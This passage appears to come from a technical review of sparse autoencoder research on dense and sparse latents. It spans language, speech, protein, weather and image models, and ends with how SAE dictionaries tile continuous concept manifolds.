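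A pair of latents like this can represent one quantity that takes both positive and negative values. An SAE needs two latents for this because a latent can't go below zero. If the quantity is 3 on one token and −2 on the next, the first latent is 3 and then 0, and the second is 0 and then 2. If the quantity is positive about as often as it is negative, each latent can fire on up to half of all tokens. One or the other is then active nearly all the time, although each looks fairly selective on its own.

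The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues also stored concepts in opposed pairs, but those were separate concepts that rarely occurred. Firing frequencies help distinguish the two cases, because the latents for a pair of rare concepts would both be inactive on most tokens.

### What the dense latents track

Some dense latents track position in the text. Sun and colleagues measured how strongly activations pointed along each latent's direction in 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens, and correlated this with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the passage. Latents for position in a sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10, while those for position in the whole passage occurred throughout the model. Paragraph latents did not respond to line breaks that the researchers inserted only for formatting, so they seem to track real paragraphs. Position is a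 natural candidate for a dense code because every token has one and it always helps predict the next token.

In the middle layers, some pairs seem to track the current topic. One latent fires over a long stretch of text, and its partner often takes over when the topic changes. In one passage a pair separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. To test whether the model uses these directions, Sun and colleagues pushed its activations towards one latent or the other while it continued a passage. A second language model then judged whether the continuation was more like the earlier text where one latent fired or the text where the other did. For several pairs, most of the changes in judgement were towards the latent whose direction had been used.

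When the judge instead compared the continuations with text that had activated the same latents in other passages, it rated 53% to 80% of cases unclear, up from 2% to 5%. The latents may therefore work like labels that the model assigns afresh in each passage, so that one active latent can stand for different concepts in different texts. Sun and colleagues could not rule out that the latents instead stand for a very abstract property that people find hard to name.

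Another group of dense latents affects the model's confidence. The last weight matrix turns an activation vector into a score for each possible next token, but some directions in the vector contribute very little to this calculation. Only 0.4% of latents in the last layer read substantially from the ten directions that contribute least, yet these latents made up 40% of the dense ones. Removing some of them changed how evenly the model spread probability over possible next tokens (the entropy of its predictions) much more than removing random latents did.

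The mechanism seems to involve a step that divides the vector by its overall size. A large value in a direction that doesn't directly affect the output scores shrinks the other values, so the scores become more even. When Sun and colleagues held the divisor fixed, the effect on entropy shrank considerably. Some latents in this group had almost no effect on entropy, so they may have other functions.

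The last layer also has latents that raise or lower the scores of tokens starting with a particular letter. Sun and colleagues found 114 of these, and 21 were dense. The one for U fired on 11% of tokens, although few English words begin with U. It presumably fires when such a word could come next, not only when one does.

In early layers, whether a token was a noun, name, verb, adjective or adverb predicted when many dense latents fired, with a score of about 0.8 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. This evidence is only a correlation, so it is weaker than the evidence for confidence. Part of speech is also a category rather than a quantity, and these kinds of words are common, so a dense latent need not represent something continuous.

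In each layer, one pair reconstructed most of the first principal component but had no obvious meaning. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar latent that fired on 20% of tokens and also had no readable meaning. A common way of finding hierarchies of concepts treats one latent as a special case of another if it fires only when the other does. Under this test, many unrelated latents wrongly counted as special cases of the frequent one.

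Overall, Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents. Most of their evidence came from SAEs of one design on one model, so the proportions could differ for other designs or models.

### Context that builds up

The topic latents also point to a problem with treating every token as a separate example, as an SAE does. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding up a separate penalty for each token in the training objective amounts, in statistical terms, to assuming that the concepts at one token are independent of those before it and that the number of active concepts follows the same distribution at every position. The independence assumption fails for topics, since a story about a wizard is still about a wizard twenty words later.

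Lubana and colleagues tested this assumption on two language models. They estimated how many dimensions the activations at each position filled across many texts, and the estimate rose steadily with position. They also found that the preceding 500 activation vectors could account for up to 80% of the variance of the next one. By chance alone, 500 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, like that of Gemma-2-2B, would account for about 22%.

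They take the rising dimension as a sign that more concepts are needed later in a text. This is plausible but doesn't follow from the measurement, because later tokens could each have the same number of active concepts, drawn from a more varied set. For the same reason, a count of active neurons doesn't determine the dimension of a population's activity.

Lubana and colleagues split the activations into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part with equal energy, then measured how well each SAE code preserved the similarities between tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.54 for the fast part but only 0.35 to 0.37 for the slow part.

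Temporal Feature Analysis, an alternative to SAEs, first predicts as much of each activation as possible from earlier tokens, then applies a sparse code only to the remainder. The predicted part scored 0.75 for slow changes. It also grouped the tokens of a story by event, while SAE codes tended to group them by word. The new method explained 73% to 79% of the variance and the better SAEs explained 71% to 79%, so reconstruction gives little reason to prefer either. The new method suggests a weaker form of the sparsity assumption for text, in which each token adds only a few new concepts to a context that may itself be dense.

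### The same autoencoder on different kinds of data

Results from different fields are hard to compare because researchers usually change the SAE along with the model. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained SAEs of the same design and size on language, image, protein and genomic models. They counted dead latents, which never fire on any input. For every language model, they could train an SAE with no dead latents. On AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, 72% of the latents were dead.

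The main cause was a large constant in the activations. Suppose one coordinate is about 1,000 on every input, while the others vary by about 1. A latent that gives this coordinate a weight of 0.01 starts with an input of about 10 and fires on everything. One with a weight of −0.01 starts at about −10 and never fires. Simon and colleagues measured the problem by *γ*, the length of the mean activation vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. When *γ* is large, the share of latents that are dead before training starts is approximately

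Φ(*t* − 4.26/*γ*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, and *t* depends on the share of latents allowed to be active. With 64 active latents out of 8,192, *t* is about 2.42. AlphaFold3 has a *γ* of about 15, so the formula predicts that 98% of latents will be dead, the same share that Simon and colleagues observed. Subtracting the mean activation before training reduced the share of dead latents to under 5%.

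A latent that fires on every input may represent a constant. Some of Gemma's dense latents may partly do this, since Sun and colleagues found a group whose directions aligned with the SAE's constant offset. A constant can't explain latents that track position or topic, because their activations vary from token to token.

In a few layers, mostly in protein and genomic models, many latents remained dead even after the mean was subtracted, because most of the variance lay in a small number of directions. In those layers, a few directions seem to matter on most inputs, which one would not expect from a large set of rarely active concepts.

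### Speech and music

*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) studied two speech models, Whisper and HuBERT, which produce one activation vector for every 20-millisecond frame. Its SAEs had 6,144 latents, with an average of 50 active on each frame. Replacing the activations in Whisper's last encoder layer with the SAE's reconstructions raised the model's word error rate only from 5.1% to 5.2%.

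Most latents fired on fewer than 10% of frames, and the most frequent ones usually fired on no more than about half. Pooling over a whole recording, like pooling over the patches of an image, raised frequencies to as much as 100%.

Most of the features they identified were events, such as laughter, sneezes, sighs and the start or end of speech. To look for phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, they labelled a latent with a phoneme if more than half of the frames that activated it contained that phoneme. At least one active latent had the correct label in 92% of frames for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. This test is lenient because a frame with 50 active latents has many chances to include a correct one.

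Aparin and colleagues had to remove 1,152 latents, or 19% of the dictionary, to make the spoken letter A almost unrecognisable. They contrast this with text models, where removing tens of latents can be enough to erase information about gender or occupation. Although few latents were active at a time, each sound involved many latents. Similarly, sparse activity in the rat auditory cortex does not come from narrowly tuned neurons.

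These results may make audio look sparser than it is. Aparin and colleagues also tried EnCodec, a model that compresses sound for playback, but left it out because its code was not sparse enough. The SAE used only about as many latents as EnCodec had dimensions. A model that reproduces recordings has to keep their loudness, pitch and background noise, so EnCodec may be the best test of continuous quantities in sound. But a large constant in the activations could also have left many latents unused.

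Music made up about 45% of the SAEs' training data, and some latents responded to it, including one for guitar playing. But both models were built for speech, so these results are weak evidence about how a music model would represent melody or rhythm.

### Proteins

Protein language models read a protein as a string of amino acids and produce one activation vector for each. Their SAE dictionaries are similar in size to those for text. Simon and Zou's *InterPLM* (2024) expanded 320 dimensions to 10,240 latents, with a penalty to make them sparse. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), an SAE for a much larger model activates exactly 64 of its 16,384 latents for each amino acid.

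*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025) shows that the number of active latents needed depends on the task. It studies ESM2-3B, which supplies the input for a model that predicts how proteins fold. The loss in predicting amino acids rose by 2.5 to 3.0 with fewer than 10 active latents, but by close to zero with more than 100. Guessing evenly among the 20 standard amino acids gives a total loss of about 3.0.

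On 17 test proteins, shape predictions from the SAE's reconstruction were off by an average of 3.2 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), compared with 2.9 for the original activations and 15.1 without them. Reasonable predictions needed only 8 to 32 active latents, fewer than in the other test. But the two tests used different layers, which may explain part of the difference.

Most of the known features were localised. With 100 active latents out of 20,480, the SAEs had good matches for 233 of 476 concepts from a database of annotated proteins. They covered about 76% of protein domains, which are distinct sections of a protein, but at most 16% of short motifs. Parsan and colleagues also found a latent for hydrophobicity, the tendency to avoid water. Every amino acid has this property to some degree, so it isn't localised like a binding site. The model does use this latent, since turning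 it down made the predicted surface of the protein myoglobin 31.5% more accessible to water.

The database lists sites and regions, which makes localised features easier to confirm than graded ones. There is little evidence about how many latents in protein models are dense. Dead latents are better documented. In ESM3, their share ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

### Weather

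MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained SAEs on GraphCast, a forecasting model that covers the globe with 40,962 points and represents each with 512 numbers. They tried between 16 and 256 active latents per point. The reconstruction error followed an approximate power law, so each doubling of the number of active latents reduced the error by a similar proportion. The curve doesn't show how many latents would be enough to account for all the active concepts.

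The main SAE for the weather model had 32 active latents out of 4,096. One latent responded to tropical cyclones, which were present at only about one in 10,000 of the sampled points. It identified them with an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. Strengthening or weakening this latent made predicted hurricanes stronger or weaker, and the forecasts stayed physically plausible except at the largest increase.

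The SAEs had a much smaller advantage over neurons for atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air. A single neuron scored 0.30, not far below most of the SAEs, perhaps because atmospheric rivers are closely related to the amount of water vapour, which has a value everywhere.

Other latents followed daily and yearly cycles. Two matched the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast doesn't receive as input. One responded to unusually high rainfall and another to the opposite pattern, like the opposite pairs in Gemma. But an SAE trained on a copy of GraphCast with random weights also had latents with daily and seasonal cycles, so periodicity alone does not show that the model learned a concept. Some latents in the trained model reflected the layout of its grid instead of the weather.

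MacMillan and Ouellette switched to a fixed number of active latents after preliminary trials with a sparsity penalty, in which a small set of latents tended to fire on every example. They treated this as a training failure. It may have been one, since a large mean in the activations can cause latents to fire constantly, but the latents may also have represented quantities such as temperature and pressure, which have values at every point on Earth. Retraining with the mean subtracted would help to distinguish the two explanations. So far the evidence comes from one weather model, and mostly from one of its layers.

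### Why the counts are hard to compare

| Model | What one vector covers | Active latents | Events or categories found | Graded or cyclic quantities found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text retrievers (Clavié and colleagues) | One token | 16 of 32,768 (0.05%) | Words, topics | – |
| Whisper and HuBERT (Aparin and colleagues) | 20 milliseconds of sound | 50 of 6,144 (0.8%) | Phonemes, laughter, sneezes | – |
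| ESM2-3B (Parsan and colleagues) | One amino acid | 100 of 20,480 (0.5%) | Domains, motifs | Hydrophobicity |
| GraphCast (MacMillan and Ouellette) | About 12,000 square kilometres | 32 of 4,096 (0.8%) | Cyclones, atmospheric rivers | Time of day, season, sea-ice extent |

The researchers chose all four L0 values. The vectors also cover very different amounts of input. A written word may be a single token with 16 active latents. The same word, spoken in 0.4 seconds, takes up 20 frames with about 1,000 active entries in total, though many will be repeat activations of the same latents. A cyclone 500 kilometres across covers about 16 of GraphCast's points, while a protein domain can extend over many amino acids. Each vector also contains information from its surroundings, because these models combine data across positions.

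Counting the different latents that fire during a whole sentence, recording or storm would allow a fairer comparison, but it would not distinguish brief activity from constant activity. In the speech models, for example, a latent that fired on few frames could still count as active in nearly every recording.

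## How sparse the concepts of image models are

Image models allow the closest comparison with the visual cortex, because researchers can show them the same kinds of photographs and compute the same sparseness scores. Researchers can also train SAEs on these models to see how many latents it takes to describe an image.

### Units in image networks

In *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2017) measured sparseness in AlexNet and VggNet, two convolutional networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They showed each network 2,000 photographs and computed the Treves-Rolls index for single units and across all the units of a layer. They left out the rescaling, but with 2,000 images the omission changes a lifetime score by at most 0.0005. Units in the top convolutional layers had the sparsest responses, although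 nothing in the training objective rewarded sparseness.

Zhuang and colleagues also report similar sparseness in networks with random weights, and they attribute part of it to the ReLU, so the result may not support Graham's prediction that any learner fitted to natural scenes will become sparse. A version of AlexNet with a sigmoid function, whose output is always positive, was much less sparse and still classified about half of the test photographs correctly. When they added a penalty on activity, accuracy fell as one layer became sparser but stayed about the same over a wide range of sparseness in another.

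*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) reports that sparse activations are common in vision transformers and that deeper and wider models tend to have a smaller share of nonzero units. These models normally use an activation function that is smoother than the ReLU and rarely gives exactly zero, so the experimenters replaced it with a ReLU before counting. This lowered accuracy only from 47.8% to 47.6%. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026) adds that sparsity in vision transformers depends strongly on the architecture, model size and training images, so no single percentage describes them all.

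### A dictionary for DINOv2

The most detailed study of concepts in an image model is Fel and colleagues' study of DINOv2. On average, 8 of the 32,000 latents in their SAE are active on each patch, so the average latent is active on 0.025% of patches. The latents' directions are spread over many of the model's units, almost as evenly as random directions would be, so a few active latents can still involve most of the units.

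Among most latents, the rarer ones tended to fire more strongly. Three exceptions fired weakly across the whole dataset, indicating whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. If all three fired on every patch, they would account for three of the eight active latents in an average code, while making up 0.01% of the dictionary.

DINOv2 also produces five vectors that don't belong to any patch: a class token, which summarises the image, and four registers, which give the model extra room for information about the whole image. Hundreds of latents fired only on registers. The ones that Fel and colleagues inspected responded to lighting, motion blur, lens effects and artistic style. The registers therefore hold some information, such as lighting, that every patch might otherwise have to encode, which leaves more of each patch's code for local content.

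### Why the representation looks partly dense

An SAE that allows only 8 active latents per patch can't directly show that a representation is dense. Fel and colleagues call DINOv2's representation partly dense because of the three position latents, the arrangement of the dictionary directions, and the shape of the activations.

The linear representation hypothesis requires directions that are nearly orthogonal. Fel and colleagues computed an arrangement of 32,000 directions whose largest overlap was 0.066. The learned directions overlapped more than those in this arrangement, and more than random ones. Some pairs pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, such as latents for vertical and horizontal lines, or for white and black shirts. The overlap of an opposite pair is nearly 1 in absolute value, so the dictionary formally fails the condition, though each pair may represent the two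 ends of one axis, as in Gemma.

Some of this overlap may come from the SAE. To make their dictionaries repeatable, Fel and colleagues required every direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, so if the activations have a lot in common, the directions will too. They also suggest that the SAE may place more directions where the activations vary most. How often two latents fired together explained only about 8% of the variation in how much their directions overlapped.

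Fel and colleagues studied position without relying on the SAE, by training linear decoders to read each patch's location from the activations of every layer. In early layers the decoders were almost perfect, and the directions they used spanned many dimensions. Accuracy fell sharply after layer 8, and by the last layers the directions lay in a plane. Fel and colleagues compare this to a change from place cells, which each respond to one location, to a code with one axis for horizontal position and another for vertical. Such a code is dense, because every patch has a value on both axes, but it uses only two of the 768 dimensions.

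They also looked at all the patches of one image together. A few principal components captured most of the variation between patches, and their values changed smoothly across the image, often following the outlines of objects. Position correlated mostly with the third to fifth components, and the smoothness remained after they removed the effect of position, so position was not the main reason for it.

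The small number of dimensions is not evidence against sparse concepts. If the vectors for all the patches in a photograph combine the same ten concepts, they span at most ten dimensions, however many concepts the model has. The smooth changes are more informative, because they suggest that concepts take intermediate values across patches instead of switching on and off. But neighbouring parts of a photograph usually look alike, so some of the smoothness may come from the photographs.

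### Latents that fire away from the object

Fel and colleagues then asked which latents matter for classifying images, outlining objects and estimating depth. They trained a linear readout for each task and ranked latents by their average activation and by how closely their directions matched the readout's weights.

For several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important latents fired across much of the image but not on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. They stop firing when the animal is removed, so they are not background detectors. The researchers covered random parts of each image in 8,000 different ways and recorded the latent's activation each time. Covering the animal affected the activation most, even though the latent fired elsewhere. The classifier averages over patches, so spreading evidence about the animal across the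 image may help classification when part of the animal is hidden.

A latent that is active on a patch may represent something outside that patch, and a latent that rarely fires across a dataset can still fire on most patches of a single image. Suppose one image in 1,000 contains a rabbit, and the rabbit's "Elsewhere" latent fires only in those images, on 200 of the 256 patches in each. It then fires on less than 0.1% of all patches but on 78% of the patches in an image with a rabbit.

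The 50 most important latents for outlining objects all fired along edges or boundaries. For depth, Fel and colleagues altered images in five ways, for example by blurring or warping them, and grouped 100 latents by how their activations changed. Three families emerged:

- latents for perspective, such as converging lines
- latents for shadows and gradual changes in light
- latents for changes between fine and coarse texture.

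Many latents responded to a mixture of depth cues, such as shadows and converging lines. Every visible surface has a depth, but a given patch may contain neither of these cues. The latents that help estimate a quantity can therefore be sparse even if the quantity has a value everywhere.

### Sums of mixtures

As an alternative to the linear representation hypothesis, Fel and colleagues propose the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. It groups the dictionary into sets of reference points called archetypes. An activation is a sum of mixtures, one from each active group:

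*x* = (*z*₁₁ *a*₁₁ + *z*₁₂ *a*₁₂ + …) + (*z*₂₁ *a*₂₁ + *z*₂₂ *a*₂₂ + …) + …

Each *a* is an archetype. The weights *z* within a pair of brackets are nonnegative and add up to 1, so each bracket is a convex mixture of archetypes. For a patch showing a rabbit, one group might place it among animals, another between left and right, and a third between near and far. Only a few groups are active at once, but several archetypes can be active within each. This is block sparsity with tight limits on the variation inside a group.

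The idea draws on the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who describes concepts as regions in which anything between two members is also a member. It also resembles how transformers work. An attention head, the component that moves information between patches, outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the patches. The layer adds up its heads' outputs, so it can produce sums of mixtures. However, the vectors being mixed change from image to image, so they are not a fixed set of archetypes. Every head also contributes to every patch, so the mechanism gives no reason to expect only a few active groups.

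Fel and colleagues say their experimental evidence is compatible with the hypothesis but does not prove it. In one test, they moved in a straight line from one patch's activation to another's, and the points in between quickly became unlike any real activation. Paths that stepped between similar real activations stayed close to the data. They count this in favour of the hypothesis, but the region it predicts is a sum of convex regions, which is itself convex and so contains every straight line between its points. The result therefore fits the hypothesis only if different patches use different groups, or if real activations fill only part of the region. The same result would also appear if the activations lay on any curved surface.

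In another test, they described every patch in an image as a mixture of archetypes from a single group. About ten archetypes were enough to match the SAE's error. This is impressive because mixtures are very restricted. However, the archetypes were fitted to each image separately, whereas the SAE used one dictionary for all images. The test also used only one group, so it provides no evidence about sums. The remaining evidence is that archetypes formed clusters that tended to be active together, while the SAE's latents showed no such clusters.

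Even if the hypothesis is true, activations from one layer can't generally reveal the groups. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles, one upside down, and also of three line segments, so someone who saw only the hexagon couldn't tell whether two or three concepts were active. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to separate the groups.

### How many latents CLIP needs

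Much of the other work on image SAEs concerns CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports 300 to 700 active latents per patch, compared with 20 to 50 per token for GPT-2. Patches near the centre of the image, where photographers tend to put their subject, had the most active latents.

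*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software toolkit and a collection of SAEs, suggests several reasons for the difference. Images may be denser than text, or SAE training methods developed for language may suit images poorly. Patch size could also matter, because this version of CLIP divides an image into only 49 patches, and each covers far more than a word's worth of content. An image with 500 active latents on each patch has about 25,000 active entries, about as many as 1,000 tokens of text with 25 each. However, the choice to compare one image with 1,000 tokens rather than 100 is arbitrary.

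The tables in *Prisma* suggest another reason the counts differ, which is how accurately the SAE has to reconstruct the activations. For 11 of CLIP's 12 layers, one set of SAEs explained at least 98% of the variance with about 1,100 to 2,100 active latents. In the remaining layer, a sparsity penalty five times as strong cut the number to 718, and the SAE still explained 91%. An SAE trained only on patches explained 72% of the variance in one layer with 89 active latents. CLIP's vectors have 768 entries, so a code with over 1,000 active latents uses more numbers than the vector it describes. The difference between the 8 active latents in the DINOv2 study and the hundreds in CLIP therefore reflects choices about how to train the SAEs as well as differences between the models.

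### Selective and steerable latents

SAE latents in CLIP can still be selective. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on CLIP's class token, with about 20 latents active per image. They scored each latent by the similarity of the images that activated it, measured with a separate image model. The best of CLIP's own neurons scored 0.01, and the best latents in their largest dictionaries scored 1.00. These are only the top scores, and a larger dictionary has more chances to contain a very selective latent.

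But size can't explain the whole improvement, because even dictionaries with no more latents than CLIP has dimensions had top scores between 0.57 and 0.86. Much of the gain may therefore come from finding better axes, which doesn't require superposition. People also tended to agree with the scores. When 71 participants compared sets of images, they chose the higher-scoring set as more focused on one thing 79% of the time, and 94% of the time when the scores differed most.

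Pach and colleagues also changed single latents in the image encoder of LLaVA, a chatbot that can discuss pictures. This could make LLaVA mention a concept that wasn't in the picture or stop mentioning one that was, without any change to its language model.

Joseph and colleagues measured steering more systematically by setting a latent to a high value on every patch and recording how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Of 12,000 latents in the last layer, 1,322 had a concentrated effect, and about 100 moved all the probability to a single concept. In a sample of a quarter of the latents and a quarter of the neurons, latents reached about 550 concepts and neurons only about 50. But the SAE had 64 times as many latents as the layer had neurons. The sample must have contained about 12,000 latents and 190 neurons, so each neuron reached more concepts on average than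 each latent.

Someone can fool CLIP by writing "tiger" on a picture of something else. Joseph and colleagues used steering to make CLIP more resistant to this, by suppressing latents that respond to writing. Steering is less clean in models that generate pictures, where *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that changing ordinary SAE latents tended to produce noisy images. Steering can also succeed without a sparse code. *Prisma* cites an SAE that people have used to steer an image generator even though 122,631 of its latents were active at once.

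Some latents also respond similarly to areas of the human brain. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared latents from several image models with brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. The latents most similar to areas selective for faces, bodies, scenes, words or food tended to respond to the same things. But the comparison used the latents' values before the ReLU set any of them to zero, so it is evidence about selectivity, not sparseness.

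### Quality scores that disagree

If sparsity made latents interpretable, sparser SAEs should score better on other measures of quality. Chiaburu and colleagues tested this with 27 SAEs, one for each combination of three image models, three sets of photographs and three SAE designs. Each SAE had 12,288 latents.

The interpretability test was adapted from the usual one for language models. Each image was divided into a 4 × 4 grid, and one model described each square in words. A language model then used these descriptions to explain a latent's activations and predict them. The interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The table gives averages or ranges over the nine SAEs of each design. Matching pursuit chooses latents one at a time, each accounting for part of what the earlier ones left unexplained.

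| SAE design | Active latents per patch | Largest overlap between directions | Mean interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | About 6,100 (50%) | 0.21 to 0.31 | 0.26 |
| TopK | About 2,400 (20%) | 0.75 to 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 100 (0.8%) | 0.84 to 0.99 | 0.35 |

The sparsest design had the highest interpretability score, but the design with intermediate sparsity scored far lower than the densest. Across all 27 SAEs, only three pairs of measures correlated strongly, and none of them involved the interpretability score. Two of the three correlations were in the opposite direction from what Chiaburu and colleagues expected. For example, sparser SAEs had more overlapping directions, but under the linear representation hypothesis, sparse codes and nearly orthogonal directions should go together.

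This is good evidence that a low L0 doesn't guarantee interpretable latents, but weaker evidence about the effect of sparsity itself. Each level of sparsity came from a different design, so the experiment can't separate the effect of sparsity from that of design. Training may also hardly have changed the ReLU dictionaries. Their largest overlap was the same to four decimal places for all three sets of photographs, and even for two different image models with vectors of the same length, and the values are close to those of random directions.

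Chiaburu and colleagues may have underestimated how selective sparse latents are. To compute the selectivity score from Pach and colleagues, they divided the weighted similarities by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight. A latent that responds fully to 1% of images can then score at most about 0.0001, even if those images are identical. This may be why the sparsest SAEs had the lowest selectivity scores.

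The check against people was also small. Sixteen participants did the language model's task for two latents, one for branches and one for water. Their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62 over 14 images, but with so few images the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

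## What a sparse dictionary does to a continuous quantity

An SAE can use latents that rarely fire to describe a quantity that is present on every input. Suppose a network stores an angle *θ*, such as the direction a car is facing, as two activations, cos *θ* and sin *θ*. Every input has an angle and all angles are equally common, so the activation vectors are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1.

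Four latents, one for each end of the two axes, can reproduce this circle exactly, with two of them active on almost every input. If only one latent may be active at a time, the dictionary needs more directions. With *m* evenly spaced directions, every point on the circle is within 180/*m* degrees of one of them, and the best multiple of that direction leaves an error of at most sin(180°/*m*).

| Directions in the dictionary | Latents active per input | Firing frequency of each latent | Largest error | Lifetime index of each latent |
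|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 0 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| 36 | 1 | 2.8% | 0.09 | 0.97 |

The network's representation is the same in every row. By the usual threshold of a 10% firing frequency, all the latents in the dictionaries of 4 and 8 are dense, and none of the latents in the dictionary of 36 are. A low firing frequency is therefore not evidence that a concept is rare. Reconstruction quality would not reveal the problem, since even the 8 directions explain 95% of the variance. A better clue is that the 36 latents never fire together but between them cover every input.

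### Why training adds directions

SAEs trained on circles do spread their latents out in this way. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), an SAE with two latents used both on every point of a circle, and its constant offset centred the result. An SAE with ten latents used only some of them on each point and arranged them around the circle, though no arrangement was more natural than any other.

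The usual penalty on the sum of the latents' values helps explain this. For a point at 45 degrees, the four-latent code needs two values of 0.71, which add to 1.41, while a latent pointing at it needs only 1. Averaged over the circle, the penalty is about 1.27 with 4 directions and 1 with 36. Extra directions therefore lower the training loss even though the reconstruction doesn't need them. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves a general version of this for concepts that fill a sphere in two or more dimensions, as long as the penalty is not too strong. The proof does not cover TopK SAEs.

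A tight limit on the number of active latents has a similar effect. If a concept fills *d* dimensions and only *k* latents may describe it at a time, with *k* less than *d*, Dalili and Mahdavi show that the number of directions needed for an error below *ε* grows at least as fast as

(1/*ε*)^((*d* − *k*)/*k*)

For the angle, *d* is 2 and *k* is 1, so halving the error takes about twice as many directions. For a four-dimensional concept with one active latent, halving the error takes about eight times as many. Once *k* reaches *d*, *d* directions are enough if latents can be negative. When Dalili and Mahdavi halved the L0 of a TopK SAE from 64 to 32 in a test on synthetic data, the number of latents that carried most of a 16-dimensional concept rose from about 32 to 647, while the number for a four-dimensional concept stayed at about 8.

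But SAEs don't always add directions. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found that for a circle of fixed radius, adding latents could keep lowering the loss even when there were already dozens. When the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, probably one for the positive direction of each axis and one for the negative.

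A likely reason is that a ReLU latent responds to how far a point lies along its direction. A point at distance 2 from the origin and 60 degrees off that direction produces the same activation as a point at distance 1 on it, so no threshold can select for angle alone. TopK latents can separate angles, but Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. If real concepts vary in strength, as seems likely, these SAEs might represent them with a few dense latents in opposite pairs, like many of the dense latents in Gemma.

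### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues replace the directions of the linear representation hypothesis with concept manifolds, which are low-dimensional and often curved sets of activations along which a concept varies. An activation vector is then a sum of points, one from each active manifold:

*x* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + …

This is the ordinary linear hypothesis if every manifold is a straight ray from the origin. Bhalla and colleagues still assume that few manifolds are active at once, but describing one active manifold may take several latents. A circle has one intrinsic dimension, since a single angle gives the position on it, but it spans two dimensions of activation space. A helix also has one intrinsic dimension but spans three.

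An SAE captures a manifold if the same small group of latents reproduces every point on it. The alternative is tiling, in which different latents cover different parts. Bhalla and colleagues call tiling "shattering" if the parts hardly overlap, as with the 36 directions above. They call it "dilution" if each point activates a group of several latents, the groups overlap, and the total number of latents far exceeds the number of dimensions the manifold occupies.

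They prove that capture occurs under three conditions. For a manifold that fills *k* dimensions, *k* of the dictionary's directions must span exactly those dimensions, all overlaps between directions must be below 1/(2*k* − 1), and the SAE's reconstruction error on the manifold must be small. The theorem assumes that the dictionary already contains the right directions, but training may not find them. It also applies to an idealised decoder that searches for the best code and can use negative values.

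That last assumption matters for a circle centred on zero, where the overlaps must be below 1/3. Any set of directions that can reach the whole circle without negative coefficients includes a pair that overlaps by more than 1/3. An ordinary SAE's latents can't be negative, so it can't meet the conditions unless its offset shifts the circle.

Bhalla and colleagues built synthetic data to see what training produces. They used eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in six versions each. They placed each of the 48 shapes in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and made every data point the sum of points from four shapes. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and L0 from 3 to 25. At low L0, unrelated shapes shared latents and each shape shattered. At intermediate L0, compact groups of latents captured the shapes. At high L0, many redundant latents fired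 at each point, and the shapes were diluted.

Bhalla and colleagues report that capture was best at an L0 near 4. This is surprisingly low. The shapes fill 2.6 dimensions on average, so four of them should need at least 10 latents. The pattern of latents firing together matched the true shapes most clearly at an L0 of about 8 to 16, which is closer to that estimate. If the estimate is right, the best L0 depends on the number of dimensions rather than the number of concepts, as it did for the clusters that Hindupur and colleagues tested.

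The test was also easier than a real layer would be in that it did not require superposition. The 48 shapes fill 126 dimensions in total, just under the 128 available.

### Weekdays, years and temperatures

Bhalla and colleagues looked for the same patterns in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. They wrote prompts that varied one thing at a time, such as the number in a sentence about the temperature outside, and recorded the activation at the last token. Days of the week formed a ring, years a helix and colours a bowl-shaped surface, while temperatures and ages lay along lines.

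Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs, with at least 32,768 latents and an L0 of 64 or more in most cases. For each concept, they picked latents one at a time, each explaining as much of the remaining variance as possible. The share of variance explained kept rising well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions the concept filled. They conclude that the SAEs had diluted the concepts instead of capturing them compactly.

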